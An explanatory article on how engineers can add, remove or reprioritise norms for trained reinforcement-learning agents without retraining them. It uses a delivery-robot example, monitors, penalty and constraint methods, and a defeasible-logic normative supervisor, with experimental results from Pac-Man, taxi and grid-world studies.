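# Changing the norms of a trained reinforcement-learning agent without retraining it

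## Trained policies, norms and the changes made to them

Reinforcement learning is a method of training software agents by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many attempts, learns the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars. An agent that works among people must also follow rules, from traffic law to courtesy, and those rules keep changing after training ends. When a rule changes, engineers usually retrain the agent, because training blends the effects of all the rules into a single set of learned numbers. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid retraining, which differ in what an engineer must prepare beforehand, which changes they can handle and which guarantees still hold afterwards.

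For example, a delivery robot might be trained only to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer's door as quickly as possible. The route through the park takes two moves and the route along the street takes three, so the robot learns to go through the park. After training, the city bans robots from the park.

### What training leaves behind

Researchers model the robot's environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the transition probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ.

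In the example, the states are the depot, the park, two stretches of street and the door. Every move succeeds, so each transition probability is 0 or 1. The move that reaches the door earns a reward of 10, all other moves earn 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy is the trained rule that maps each state to an action. It is usually based on a set of Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted future reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. At the depot, moving into the park earns nothing at once and 10 one step later, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving into the street earns the same 10 two steps later, so its Q-value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, which here is moving into the park.

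The robot does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate these values from experience. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis, describes the standard procedure, Q-learning. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, the agent corrects its old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update. The first successful delivery raises only the value of the final move. Later runs raise the values of earlier moves, one state at a time, back to the depot. While learning, the agent occasionally takes a random action to avoid missing a better route.

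When training ends, a table or a network remains. A table holds one number for each pair of state and action, so it becomes unmanageable in large environments. For these, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, uses two kinds of neural network instead. A deep Q-network takes a description of the state and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Proximal policy optimisation adjusts the weights of a network that outputs action probabilities directly, without Q-values. This difference matters when a rule forbids the highest-ranked action, because Q-values also identify the second-best one. The method in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025), which plans around a trained policy, requires such a ranking. But a Q-table does not record how its numbers came about. The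 entry 8.1 for the street could reflect a long route, a small reward or the lasting effect of an old penalty.

### Norms, safety constraints and rewards

A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. It governs how the agent ought to act, and the agent may act otherwise. Neufeld accordingly defines a violation as something that is obligatory and yet not the case. (Permissions stand apart: one can leave a permission unused, but one cannot violate it.)

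A safety constraint requires that some bad event never happens, so a run fails for good if the event happens once. Norms usually also guide what an agent should do after a violation. For example, a robot that has entered a forbidden park should still leave, or at least go slowly. Writing "stay out of the park" as "the robot is always outside the park" loses this guidance. A robot inside the park contradicts the rule, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the robot may do as it likes.

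Neufeld uses this point to prove that linear temporal logic, a common language for safety constraints, has no operator for "it is obligatory that". The negation of an obligation is a permission, and no run can violate a permission, so a run that complies with the obligation also complies with its negation. Yet no run can make both a formula and its negation true. The proof assumes only that the agent can comply with at least one obligation. The logic can still describe the runs in which a violation occurs, and most work on norms for learning agents uses it indirectly in this way.

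Norms also differ from rewards, though many methods turn them into numbers. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) criticises an earlier framework that he helped design, because it converts moral judgements into rewards and lets the agent balance them against its task. He argues that complying with a norm is an obligation, not a preference to negotiate. For example, a penalty of 0.5 for entering the park lowers the value of the delivery robot's park route from 9 to 8.5, which is still above the street's 8.1, so the robot goes through the park. Only a penalty above 0.9 sends it to the street. If the delivery earned 100 instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 9, so a penalty large enough to enforce the norm in one setting can be too small in another.

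Rewarding an agent for obeying norms has its own fault, which AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) illustrates with a pedestrian crossing. The sentence "if pedestrians are present, stop" is true whenever nobody is there, so an agent rewarded for keeping it collects rewards on an empty road and may dawdle to collect more. Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld, who describe their own research in the article, penalise violations instead.

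### Labels and the kinds of norm

Norms refer to things like parks, parcels and noon, but a policy takes coordinates or pixels as input. A labelling function connects the two by assigning to each state the set of propositions that are true there, such as "in the park" or "after dark". In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan label state-action pairs, so that norms can govern actions as well as states. Alcaraz notes that a system can compute the labels when the agent enters a state instead of storing them in advance.

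Most of this research assumes that a correct labelling function exists. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede that the assumption would be strong in many real problems, and suggest that an object detector, for instance, could supply labels from images. The labels also limit later changes to the norms. If no component recognises playgrounds, nobody can add a norm about playgrounds by editing a list. Counts-as rules, or constitutive norms, can build new concepts ("driving at 65 km/h counts as speeding"), but only from existing labels.

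Expressing rules about order and deadlines requires a language that can refer to time. Linear temporal logic over finite traces adds temporal operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Its formulas are evaluated along a trace, which is a finite sequence of label sets. ♢φ is true if φ holds now or later in the trace, and □φ is true if φ holds at every point from now on. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every point before it. The formulas below follow the patterns of Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, and each is true of exactly the traces in which someone violates the norm.

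| Kind of norm | Everyday example | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Keep ten metres from the cars ahead and behind | ♢ ¬gap |
| Prohibition | Do not exceed 50 km/h in town | ♢ (town ∧ fast) |
| Conditional obligation | If pedestrians are at the crossing, stop | ♢ (pedestrians ∧ ¬stop) |
| Permission as exception | An ambulance may exceed the limit | none: it lifts the prohibition |
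| Contrary-to-duty obligation | If the car behind is closer than ten metres, slow down to widen the gap in front | ♢ (close_behind ∧ ¬slow_down) |
| Maintenance obligation | Wear a helmet from mounting the bicycle until dismounting | ♢ (mount ∧ (¬dismount U ¬helmet)) |
| Achievement obligation | Once your spouse asks you to go shopping, do so before the shops close | ♢ (asked ∧ (¬shopped U closed)) |

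An explicit permission differs from the absence of a prohibition because it overrides a prohibition that would otherwise apply. Alcaraz treats such a permission as a true exception, so an ambulance that is permitted to speed violates nothing. On another reading, the ambulance still commits one violation, and the world in which it speeds is less than ideal. The choice of reading affects any method that counts violations.

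A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because the agent has violated another norm. For example, the robot might be required to stay out of the park but, if it is in the park, to go at walking pace. Neufeld distinguishes cases in which the required act compensates for the violation, as in many legal rules, from cases in which it only keeps a bad situation from getting worse. In the compensatory case, the agent may, in theory, break the primary rule any number of times, provided it compensates each time.

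In the table, "maintenance" means a duty that lasts from a trigger to a deadline. In Neufeld's thesis and in the work of Adam and Eiter, the word instead covers norms that apply at every moment without a deadline.

### Monitors

The current state does not always show whether the robot is keeping a norm. Suppose the robot must deliver each parcel before noon on the day it collects it. The violation formula is ♢ (collected ∧ (¬delivered U noon)). A monitor is a small automaton that reads the labels step by step and records the part of the history relevant to the norm. For this norm, it needs only three states. The monitor starts in "nothing due" and moves to "delivery due" when the robot collects a parcel. If the robot delivers the parcel before noon, the monitor returns to "nothing due"; otherwise it moves to "violated" at noon.

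Formally, the agent's state combines its place in the environment with the state of every monitor. This restores the Markov assumption, since "at the depot with a delivery due" and "at the depot with nothing due" become different states. It also multiplies the number of states, so five places and two monitors with three states each can give forty-five combinations.

Once an automaton built directly from a violation formula enters the "violated" state, it stays there. That would suit a safety constraint, but not a deadline that the robot can miss again tomorrow. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore reset the monitor after each violation. For an ordinary conditional obligation or an achievement obligation, the monitor returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force and the agent can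 violate it again at the next step.

Monitors can also take account of what may still happen. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use four verdicts, based on whether the trace so far satisfies a formula and whether any continuation could change that. "Never enter the park" is currently satisfied while the robot stays out and permanently violated once it goes in. "Deliver the parcel at some point" is currently violated until the delivery and permanently satisfied afterwards. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) shows that a single automaton can hold the information for all four verdicts.

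Building the automaton in advance can take a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Winkler and colleagues propose using progression instead, which rewrites the formula during the run so that after each step it contains only what remains to be checked. For example, after a delivery on the street, "Deliver the parcel and never enter the park" becomes "never enter the park". In their tests without arithmetic, progression handled 18 per cent more benchmarks than the automata, which ran out of time on large formulas. Where both succeeded, the automata were about twice as fast. If the norms change often, a designer has to choose between rebuilding the automaton at each change and doing more computation at every step.

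### Updates, costs and guarantees

The norm base is the explicit list of norms in force and their priorities, which engineers keep outside the policy. A norm update adds, removes or reprioritises a norm after the agent has been trained. The city's ban on robots in the park adds a norm, and a later permission for urgent medicine adds another that defeats the ban. Repealing the ban removes a norm. Reprioritising changes only the order of the list. For example, if the noon deadline comes to outrank the ban, a robot that is running late should cut through the park, while one with enough time should behave as before.

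New norms can come from sources other than legislators. Adam and Eiter imagine a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule from its training but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Nobody thought to forbid this beforehand, and retraining would take too long for a car already in operation.

"Without retraining" means that the agent learns nothing further from experience after the update. The term still allows recomputation from stored models or values. The extra computation can happen at three points. Before deployment, engineers may have to build a model of the environment or train a separate value estimate for each norm that might apply. At the update, a program may have to construct a new monitor or recalculate penalties. At each step, it may have to check the next action against the norm base or plan several moves ahead. In Adam and Eiter's method, much of the computation happens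 at each step, since by default the agent makes a new short plan every time it acts. In Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's method, most of it happens before deployment.

The methods also differ in what they guarantee. Four kinds of guarantee recur:

- Compliance at the next step: the action that the agent takes now violates no norm in force, provided that such an action exists.
- Safety for ever: given a model of the environment, the agent can keep the specification at every future step, whatever the environment does.
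- Fewest violations in order of priority: the policy minimises the expected violations of the highest norm, then, among the policies that achieve this, those of the next norm, and so on.
- A bound on lost task reward: the reward that the agent gives up in order to comply stays below a stated amount.

A method can weigh reward against penalties without limiting how much reward the agent may forgo. One variant of Adam and Eiter's planning method, for example, subtracts the penalties for violations from the expected reward and picks the best balance. Similarly, checking only the next action does not prevent later violations. If a one-way lane leads only into the park the robot must avoid, the check lets the robot enter the lane because doing so violates nothing, but the robot can then only continue through the park.

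## Why a changed norm usually requires retraining

According to Adam and Eiter, adding a norm to an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning inevitably means training it again. Five premises support this claim:

1. The norm influenced the agent only during training, through rewards or through restrictions on its actions.
2. The policy stores one total for each action, not the share that each norm contributed.
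3. To comply, the agent must often change course before the forbidden act is available.
4. Some norms depend on past events that the policy does not receive as input.
5. The update makes the agent rely on states that it seldom visited in training.

The first two reasons explain why editing a written rule doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and the other three explain why blocking individual actions from outside often fails to correct it. None of the five holds for every agent and every norm, so we can't say that a changed norm always requires retraining.

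Testing them requires a slightly larger map for the delivery robot. From the start, the robot can turn left into a one-way corridor that leads through the park to the goal, which takes three moves, or turn right and follow the street, which takes five. Each move now gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The left route is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the right route 10 − 5 = 5, so a robot trained without norms goes left.

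### Norms as training signals

An engineer can convey a norm during training in two ways. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent violates the norm. With a penalty of 4 for entering the park, the left route is worth 3 and the robot learns to take the street. The other is to remove the forbidden action from the robot's choices. The robot then never enters the park, so its Q-value for entering stays at its initial value.

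Once trained, the robot chooses its actions using only its Q-values. Deleting the rule "no robots in the park" from the training program doesn't change those values.

A changed norm usually requires retraining because of how engineers tend to build reinforcement-learning agents. They can avoid retraining by checking each action against a rule base while the agent runs, or by training the agent from the start to take its rules as an input.

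### One total for each action

The robot trained with the park penalty has a Q-value of 3 for turning left and 5 for turning right. A reader of the table can't tell from the 3 that it includes a penalty, since a seven-move route without a penalty would also be worth 3. If the city repeals the ban, turning left should be worth 7 again, but the table still holds 3, so the robot keeps to the street.

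With one norm, a known penalty and a map this small, an engineer could add the 4 back by hand. With two norms, the engineer would also need to know how the 4 divides between them, and the table stores only the sum. Suppose 3 is for entering the park and 1 is for making noise near a playground on the same route. Repealing the park ban should raise the value of the left route to 6 and send the robot through the park. Repealing the noise rule should raise it only to 4, so the robot should still take the street. In a larger environment, the robot also incurs each penalty with some probability and after some delay, so the amount to add back differs from one table entry to the next.

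The same addition occurs in normative restraining bolts, a method in which the engineer lists violation formulas and attaches a penalty to each. Neufeld and colleagues write the reward from which such an agent learns as the task reward minus a sum over the norms:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − Σᵢ rᵢ Vᵢ(s, a)

Here rᵢ is the penalty for norm i, and Vᵢ(s, a) is 1 if the step violates that norm and 0 otherwise. The state s includes the states of the monitors. Each penalty appears separately in the formula, but ordinary Q-learning turns R′ into a single number per action. Neufeld and colleagues therefore list the need to retrain when norms change as one of the method's weaknesses, and their newer version keeps a separate value estimate for each norm.

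Separate records do not settle everything, because a norm's share depends on the policy that the agent follows. For a fixed policy π, the total splits exactly:

Q^π(s, a) = Q_R^π(s, a) − Σᵢ rᵢ Qᵢ^π(s, a)

Q_R^π is the expected task reward under the old policy π, and Qᵢ^π is the expected number of violations of norm i. Dropping one norm's term gives the value of continuing the old policy without that norm, but the best new policy may do better. Suppose a gate halfway along the street opens into the park and saves one move. The old policy never uses the gate, so the ban contributes 0 to the value of taking the street, and dropping the ban's term leaves that value at 5. A robot free to use the gate would earn 6.

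### Cost limits and Lagrange multipliers

Some designers set a limit on violations instead of a penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected reward J_R(π) while keeping its expected cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. In the example, the cost is the number of park entries. A robot that goes left with probability p enters the park p times per delivery on average and earns an average reward of 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p. This reward increases with p, so the robot maximises it by setting p to d, the highest value the limit allows.

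| Cost limit | Share of deliveries through the park | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 | one fifth | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | half | 6 |
| 1 | all | 7 |

To find such a policy, learning algorithms often turn the limit into a price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

For a given λ, the term λd is constant, so the robot compares 7 − λ for the left route through the park with 5 for the right route. If λ is below 2, the robot always goes through the park and exceeds a limit of 0.5, and if λ is above 2, it never goes through the park and leaves the allowance unused. The routes tie only when λ is exactly 2, so only then can the robot take each one half the time and earn 6 on average. During training, the algorithm raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent stays below the limit.

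Now suppose the city tightens the limit from 0.5 to 0.2. The routes still tie at λ = 2, but the best policy goes through the park in one delivery in five instead of one in two. Knowing the final multiplier is therefore not enough to adjust the policy. The trained policy reflects the old limit only in the probabilities with which the robot turns left or right. On this map an engineer can work out the new probabilities in one line. In an environment with thousands of states, a tighter limit may require detours in many places, and the usual way to find them is more training.

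A strict prohibition corresponds to a limit of 0, for which any multiplier above 2 works. A higher limit allows a quota of violations, which fits poorly with Alcaraz's view that compliance is not negotiable. He does offer a looser variant of his agent, with a margin that lets it consider actions with slightly more expected violations. In a simulated taxi environment, the agent with a margin of one violation cut across a forbidden stretch of pavement to earn more, while the strict agent stayed on the road. The margin applies separately to each decision, so unlike a limit, it does not cap the total number of violations.

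### Complying before the forbidden act

If the city bans robots from the park after training, checking only the next action fails, as it did with the one-way lane described earlier. Turning left doesn't break the norm and is worth 7, compared with 5 for the alternative, so the robot enters the corridor, whose only exit is the park. It must then either stand still forever or break the norm. To avoid this, the robot had to choose differently one move earlier, before it could enter the park.

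Retraining solves this by lowering the values of the states that lead to the penalty. Before the ban, the Q-values along the left route are 7 at the start, 8 in the corridor and 9 in the park. With a penalty of 4, the first run after the ban lowers the corridor's value towards 4. The start's value falls towards 3 only on the next run. If each update fully replaced the old estimate, the robot would enter the park twice before switching to the street. Alcaraz's experiments use a learning rate of 0.05, so each update corrects only a twentieth of the error. At that rate, and without random exploration, the robot would enter the park 34 times before the left route's value dropped below 5. Engineers can let these violations happen in a simulator if they have a good one.

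*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a self-driving car whose road runs through private land. If the car learns only at the boundary that it may not enter, it has to turn back and find another way, though it could have chosen a lawful route from the start.

Neufeld also measured how imposing norms only after training affects an agent's play, using a small version of Pac-Man. The player collects food pellets while avoiding a ghost, and after eating a special pellet it can eat the ghost for extra points. The norms forbid eating the ghost. An agent trained without norms won 68.5 per cent of its games, with an average score of 442, and ate 0.85 ghosts per game. When a program blocked forbidden moves during play, the same agent ate no ghosts, but it won only 46.6 per cent of its games and its average score fell to 25.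 Agents trained with penalties for violations won 82 per cent and scored 434, though they still ate 0.14 ghosts per game.

Adam and Eiter's results show how many violations an agent can avoid only by acting early. In their game Gardener, an agent crosses a grid with walls and plants and must not trample the plants. On 100-by-100 grids, the original policy trampled 11.2 plants on average. Checking one move ahead reduced this to 6.0, and planning six moves ahead, with the same field of view, reduced it to 2.7. Looking further ahead thus saved more than half of the plants that the one-move check failed to save, without any retraining.

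### Norms that need inputs the policy lacks

Suppose the city lets robots use the park but requires any robot that has crossed it to clean its wheels before entering a building. A policy that receives only the robot's location cannot apply this norm only to the robots that crossed the park. At the customer's door, those robots are in the same state as robots that came along the street, so the policy prescribes the same action for both, whatever numbers the table holds.

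Adding a monitor splits the state "at the door" into two, "at the door, wheels clean" and "at the door, wheels dirty". An engineer can copy the old task values into both, because dirty wheels affect neither the robot's movements nor its task reward. But earlier training did not estimate future violations for the new states, so the engineer has to compute those estimates from a model or let the agent learn them.

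The missing input can also be a fact about the present. In a larger Pac-Man maze with a blue and an orange ghost, Neufeld replaced the Q-table with a weighted sum of features:

Q(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θₙfₙ(s, a)

Each feature f measures something about the situation, and training adjusts the weights θ. One feature counted the ghosts within one step of Pac-Man but ignored their colour. The norms at first forbade eating either ghost, and Neufeld then added a permission to eat the blue one. After retraining, the agent still ate only 0.018 blue ghosts per game, compared with 0.019 under the old norms. Retraining worked only after Neufeld split the count into one feature for each colour. The agent then ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and almost no orange ones.

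An agent can comply with its norms and still earn less reward because its input lacks information the norms depend on. In one of Alcaraz's taxi environments, the best possible score without a violation was 79, but the trained agent reached only 77. Some exceptions to the norms depended on the time of day, and the agent's input did not show when morning was about to end, so the agent took a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

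Many norms do not pose this difficulty. For example, the ban on entering the park concerns only where the robot is and where it is going, and the policy already receives that information.

### States that training neglected

An agent in training spends most of its time on the behaviour that currently looks best. Alcaraz's agents chose a random action at least 10 per cent of the time. At that minimum rate, once the delivery robot preferred the park, it would turn left onto the street in only one run out of twenty, because half of its random choices at the start would be left turns. After the ban, the robot would have to rely on what it learned in those few runs.

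An agent with too little experience of the alternatives can rank them wrongly. Suppose there is also a towpath of six moves, worth 4. The robot uses the towpath sixty times early in training, then discovers the park route and tries the street only ten times. With estimates starting at 0, a learning rate of 0.05 and correct values further along both routes, the towpath's estimate reaches 3.8 while the street's reaches only 2.0. This error doesn't affect the robot's choice while the park is open. When the park closes, the robot takes the towpath and earns 4 per delivery instead of the 5 it would earn on the street.

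Alcaraz saw something similar while training a taxi agent with norms. One passenger waited on the road, where the norms forbade the taxi to stop, and another waited at a parking spot. The agent first discovered the bonus for picking up the passenger on the road, then learned to avoid that pickup because it violated the norms. Its average reward fell, and it needed further training before it found the lawful passenger. This happened during training, so it does not measure how a norm change affects a finished policy. But an agent whose training had ended before it found the lawful passenger would have had no lawful alternative.

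More exploration during training reduces the problem but makes training longer. An engineer with an accurate model of the environment can also compute the missing values without any visits.

### Editable rules, fixed behaviour

Some systems keep their norms in a list that anyone can read and edit. This makes the specification modular, since one can change a rule without rewriting the others. For the behaviour to be modular too, changing a rule would have to change what the trained agent does and leave unrelated behaviour alone, which an editable list does not ensure.

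Norm-guided reinforcement learning, the method that Neufeld tested on Pac-Man, has a modular specification. At each training step, a program translates the current state and the norms into a logical theory, and a theorem prover checks whether the theory forbids the agent's action. If it does, the agent receives a penalty, which it records in a Q-function for compliance, separate from the one for game points. The agent then chooses actions either by a weighted sum of the two values or by picking the most rewarding action among those with the best compliance value. The size of the penalty does not matter in the second procedure, because doubling it doubles every compliance value and leaves their order unchanged.

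The rules can be abstract. In the small Pac-Man game, one norm obliges Pac-Man to be benevolent, a second rule classes eating a person as not benevolent, and a third classes eating a blue ghost as eating a person. To lift the resulting ban, Neufeld added a single permission to eat the blue ghost. Agents under the new rules behaved exactly like the agent without norms, winning 68.5 per cent of games and eating 0.85 ghosts on average. Although the edit was one line, the rules act on the agent only through penalties during training, so the new behaviour required new training, which took 9,000 games in these experiments.

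Retraining can also produce a useless policy. In the larger maze, when Neufeld tried the procedure that puts compliance strictly first, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not violate any norms.

π-NoCCHIO, the system in Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, has a richer rule base and the same limitation. It represents each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, by a program called an avatar, which contributes arguments about when a norm applies. For example, the norms forbid stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception, and the police avatar replies that the exception lapses when there is a parking spot nearby. A judging component works out which arguments survive and gives the agent −1 for each violation. The agent learns one Q-function for reward and another for violations, and it minimises violations first.

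Engineers can revise these arguments without changing the learning algorithm, but the trained agent no longer uses them, so editing an avatar after training doesn't affect the agent's choices. Alcaraz even suggests removing the avatars from the deployed system to keep each party's information private, and reconnecting them only to investigate an accident.

In its basic form, the system also adds up the violations of all norms in one Q-function, so each norm's contribution cannot be separated from the total, much as in a single reward. Alcaraz notes that designers could give each norm its own signal instead.

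π-NoCCHIO does allow one kind of change after training. An operator can force a norm on or off, and the agent adapts, because its input includes these switches and training varied them at random. In one test, the speed limit was subject to forced activation with a probability of 10 per cent, and the agent learned to respect it when that happened. The switches work only for norms that were present in training. In a footnote, Alcaraz calls adding or modifying norms afterwards "not feasible", since the agent would not know what a new norm required of it.

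Retraining took little time in these experiments. Alcaraz's agents trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor, and Adam and Eiter concede that retraining on their small Gardener examples would also take a reasonable time. The experiments therefore support the claim that an edit requires new training, but they give little evidence of how much of a burden retraining would be for a robot or a car in service.

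### When blocking is enough, and why removal is different

Retraining is most clearly unnecessary when a norm forbids a single act and the robot has a harmless alternative at that moment. Suppose the robot can announce its arrival by sounding a horn or flashing a light, and both take one move and leave it at the same door. If the city bans the horn, the engineer can block that action and let the robot use the light. The robot's later choices and rewards stay the same, so the values it learned for earlier states don't need correcting.

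Pac-Man comes close to this case in the larger mazes, where the player can usually turn away from a ghost without much loss. In one maze that Adam and Eiter used, the player ate 1.65 ghosts per game under the original policy. Checking a single move ahead cut this to between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on how much of the maze the program considered. Planning six moves ahead gave 0.02, which was little or no improvement. Some norm updates require no change to the policy. They also tested a policy that had no information about when the ghosts were edible, and it already complied almost perfectly with a ban on eating them.

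Removing a prohibition raises a different problem from adding one. If the city repeals the park ban and the engineer does nothing, the robot violates no norm, but it still takes the street and earns 5 instead of 7. Retraining is therefore less urgent, but a filter cannot replace it, because a filter can only remove actions. Unblocking the park does not raise its Q-value from 3 to 7. If the engineer enforced the ban by restricting the robot's choices in training, the table contains no useful estimate for the park. An agent that keeps a separate value estimate for each norm is easier to change. Neufeld and colleagues can drop a norm from its decisions by setting that norm's weight to 0.

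Removing a permission, by contrast, works like adding a prohibition, because acts that the permission allowed become violations. In another of Alcaraz's taxi environments, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and was allowed to exceed the speed limit. The agent wasn't penalized for waiting before the pickup, so it learned to delay the pickup until evening and then drive fast. If the city withdrew the exception after training, a filter could stop the speeding, but the taxi would still wait until evening.

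## Checking each action against an editable rule base

An engineer can leave the trained policy unchanged and check each action against an editable norm base while the agent runs. Edits then take effect at the agent's next step. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a checker, the normative supervisor, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and tested it more extensively in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

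At each step, the supervisor receives the current state and the list of possible actions. It removes the actions that violate a norm and passes the rest to the policy, which picks the one with the highest Q-value. The supervisor needs only the facts of the current state and some rules about what each action counts as, not a model of the environment.

### One decision, from state to action

The test case is again Pac-Man with a ban on eating ghosts, in a full-sized maze. The ghosts become "scared", and so edible, when he eats a power pellet. Suppose he stands at column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells north of him, at column 2, row 5. The decision then takes five steps:

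1. A translator turns the state into facts: Pac-Man is at (2, 3), a ghost is at (2, 5), and the ghost is scared.
2. Another translator turns the norm into a logical rule and adds rules that connect it to Pac-Man's moves. One of them reads: if a scared ghost is in range to the north and Pac-Man ought not to eat it, he ought not to move north.
3. The theorem prover SPINdle applies the rules to the facts and derives that Pac-Man ought not to move north.
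4. The supervisor deletes "north" from the list of possible moves.
5. The policy picks the best remaining move. If its Q-values rank north highest and east next, Pac-Man goes east.

The connecting rules are necessary because the norm is about eating, but the policy's only actions are moving in one of four directions and stopping. The ghost moves at random, so a step north might or might not end in the ghost's cell. In their rules, Neufeld and colleagues count a move as eating the ghost if it could reasonably lead to that, so the supervisor sometimes blocks a harmless move.

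### Rules that other rules can defeat

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions ("deontic") and allows further information to overturn a conclusion ("defeasible"). The logic has three types of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule yields its conclusion unless an opposing rule blocks it. A defeater blocks conclusions but yields none itself, so engineers use defeaters to express permissions. A superiority relation, written >, ranks rules that contradict each other.

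On the delivery robot's first map, entering the park from the depot has a Q-value of 9 and taking the street 8.1. Suppose the city has three defeasible rules:

- Ban: robots ought not to enter the park.
- Concert: if there is a concert in the park, robots ought not to enter it.
- Medicine: if the parcel is urgent medicine, the robot ought to enter the park, because that is the fastest route.

The city ranks Medicine > Ban and Concert > Medicine.

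Leaving strict rules aside, an obligation follows if some defeasible rule for it applies and every applicable rule against it is weaker than some applicable rule for it. When the robot carries medicine and there is no concert, Medicine applies and Concert does not. Ban opposes Medicine but is weaker, so the robot ought to enter the park. Since the robot can take only one action at a time, the supervisor treats an obligation to take one action as a prohibition of the others and removes the street from the list. If there is also a concert, Concert defeats Medicine, and the robot ought to stay out of the park.

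The city could also have written Medicine as a permission (a defeater). Medicine would then block Ban without any ranking, but it would not oblige the robot to do anything. Both routes would stay on the list, and the robot would go through the park because 9 is more than 8.1. If Ban were a strict rule, the permission would have no effect.

### Adding, removing and reordering rules

The table shows what the robot ought to do under the original rules and after each of four separate edits. "Free" means that the rules neither require the robot to enter the park nor forbid it. Two of the edits add the rule Night, which forbids robots to enter the park after dark. The last two columns assume there is no concert.

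| Edit to the original rules | Ordinary day | Concert day, no medicine | Medicine by day | Medicine at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stay out | stay out | enter | enter |
| Remove Ban | free | stay out | enter | enter |
| Add Night without ranking it | stay out | stay out | enter | free |
| Add Night and rank it above Medicine | stay out | stay out | enter | stay out |
| Rank Ban above Medicine | stay out | stay out | stay out | stay out |

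Removing Ban lets the robot enter the park on ordinary days, but it must still stay out during a concert because the Concert rule yields the same prohibition. To lift a prohibition entirely, an engineer has to find every rule that yields it.

Night, the prohibition the city added, contradicts Medicine when the robot carries medicine after dark. Neither rule outranks the other, so the prover derives neither conclusion. The supervisor removes only actions it can prove are prohibited, so driving through the park stays on the list, and the robot chooses it because it has the higher Q-value. The robot stays out of the park in this case only after someone also ranks Night above Medicine.

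Ranking Ban above Medicine reverses the conclusion for urgent deliveries, from "enter" to "stay out", although the text of every rule stays the same.

### Derogation, abrogation and annulment

Logicians studied such edits in legal codes long before anyone applied them to learning agents. In 1981, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson analysed derogation, the removal of a norm from a code. If the remaining norms still imply the removed one, the legislator must remove others too, and there is often more than one way to do so. Suppose the robot has to stay out of the park because of two rules, "robots ought not to enter green spaces" and "the park counts as a green space". Removing either rule would let the robot in. But removing the first would also let it into every other green space in the city, while removing the second may affect rules about dogs or bicycles in the park. Alchourrón and Makinson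 used a ranking of the norms to narrow down the choice.

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo used defeasible logic to model two ways in which a legislator can repeal a norm. Abrogation ends the norm from a certain date and leaves its earlier effects in place. Annulment cancels the norm retroactively, along with those effects. The distinction matters for a supervisor that keeps records. In one Pac-Man test, Neufeld and colleagues stored a fact whenever Pac-Man ate a forbidden ghost, and that fact activated other rules for the rest of the game. Deleting the prohibition mid-game would leave the stored fact in place, as abrogation does. To annul the prohibition, an engineer would also have to delete the facts that had arisen from it.

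Governatori and other colleagues also studied revisions that change only the superiority relation. Computing the conclusions of a given ranking is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the rule set. In 2014 they proved that finding a ranking that produces a desired conclusion is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Trying every ranking is feasible with three rules, but with hundreds of interacting rules, an official who knows what the robot should do may have trouble finding a ranking that makes it do so.

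### When every action breaks a norm

Sometimes the supervisor would have to delete every action, for instance when Pac-Man stands in a passage between two scared ghosts. It then looks for the lesser evil. For each possible action, the supervisor assumes that the action is obligatory and runs the prover again. The assumption defeats every rule that forbids the action. The supervisor then computes a score:

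score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The policy chooses among the actions with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle of the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. The principle favours the norm that conflicts with the fewest others, and Kumārila discussed it in the seventh century in connection with conflicting commands in the Vedas.

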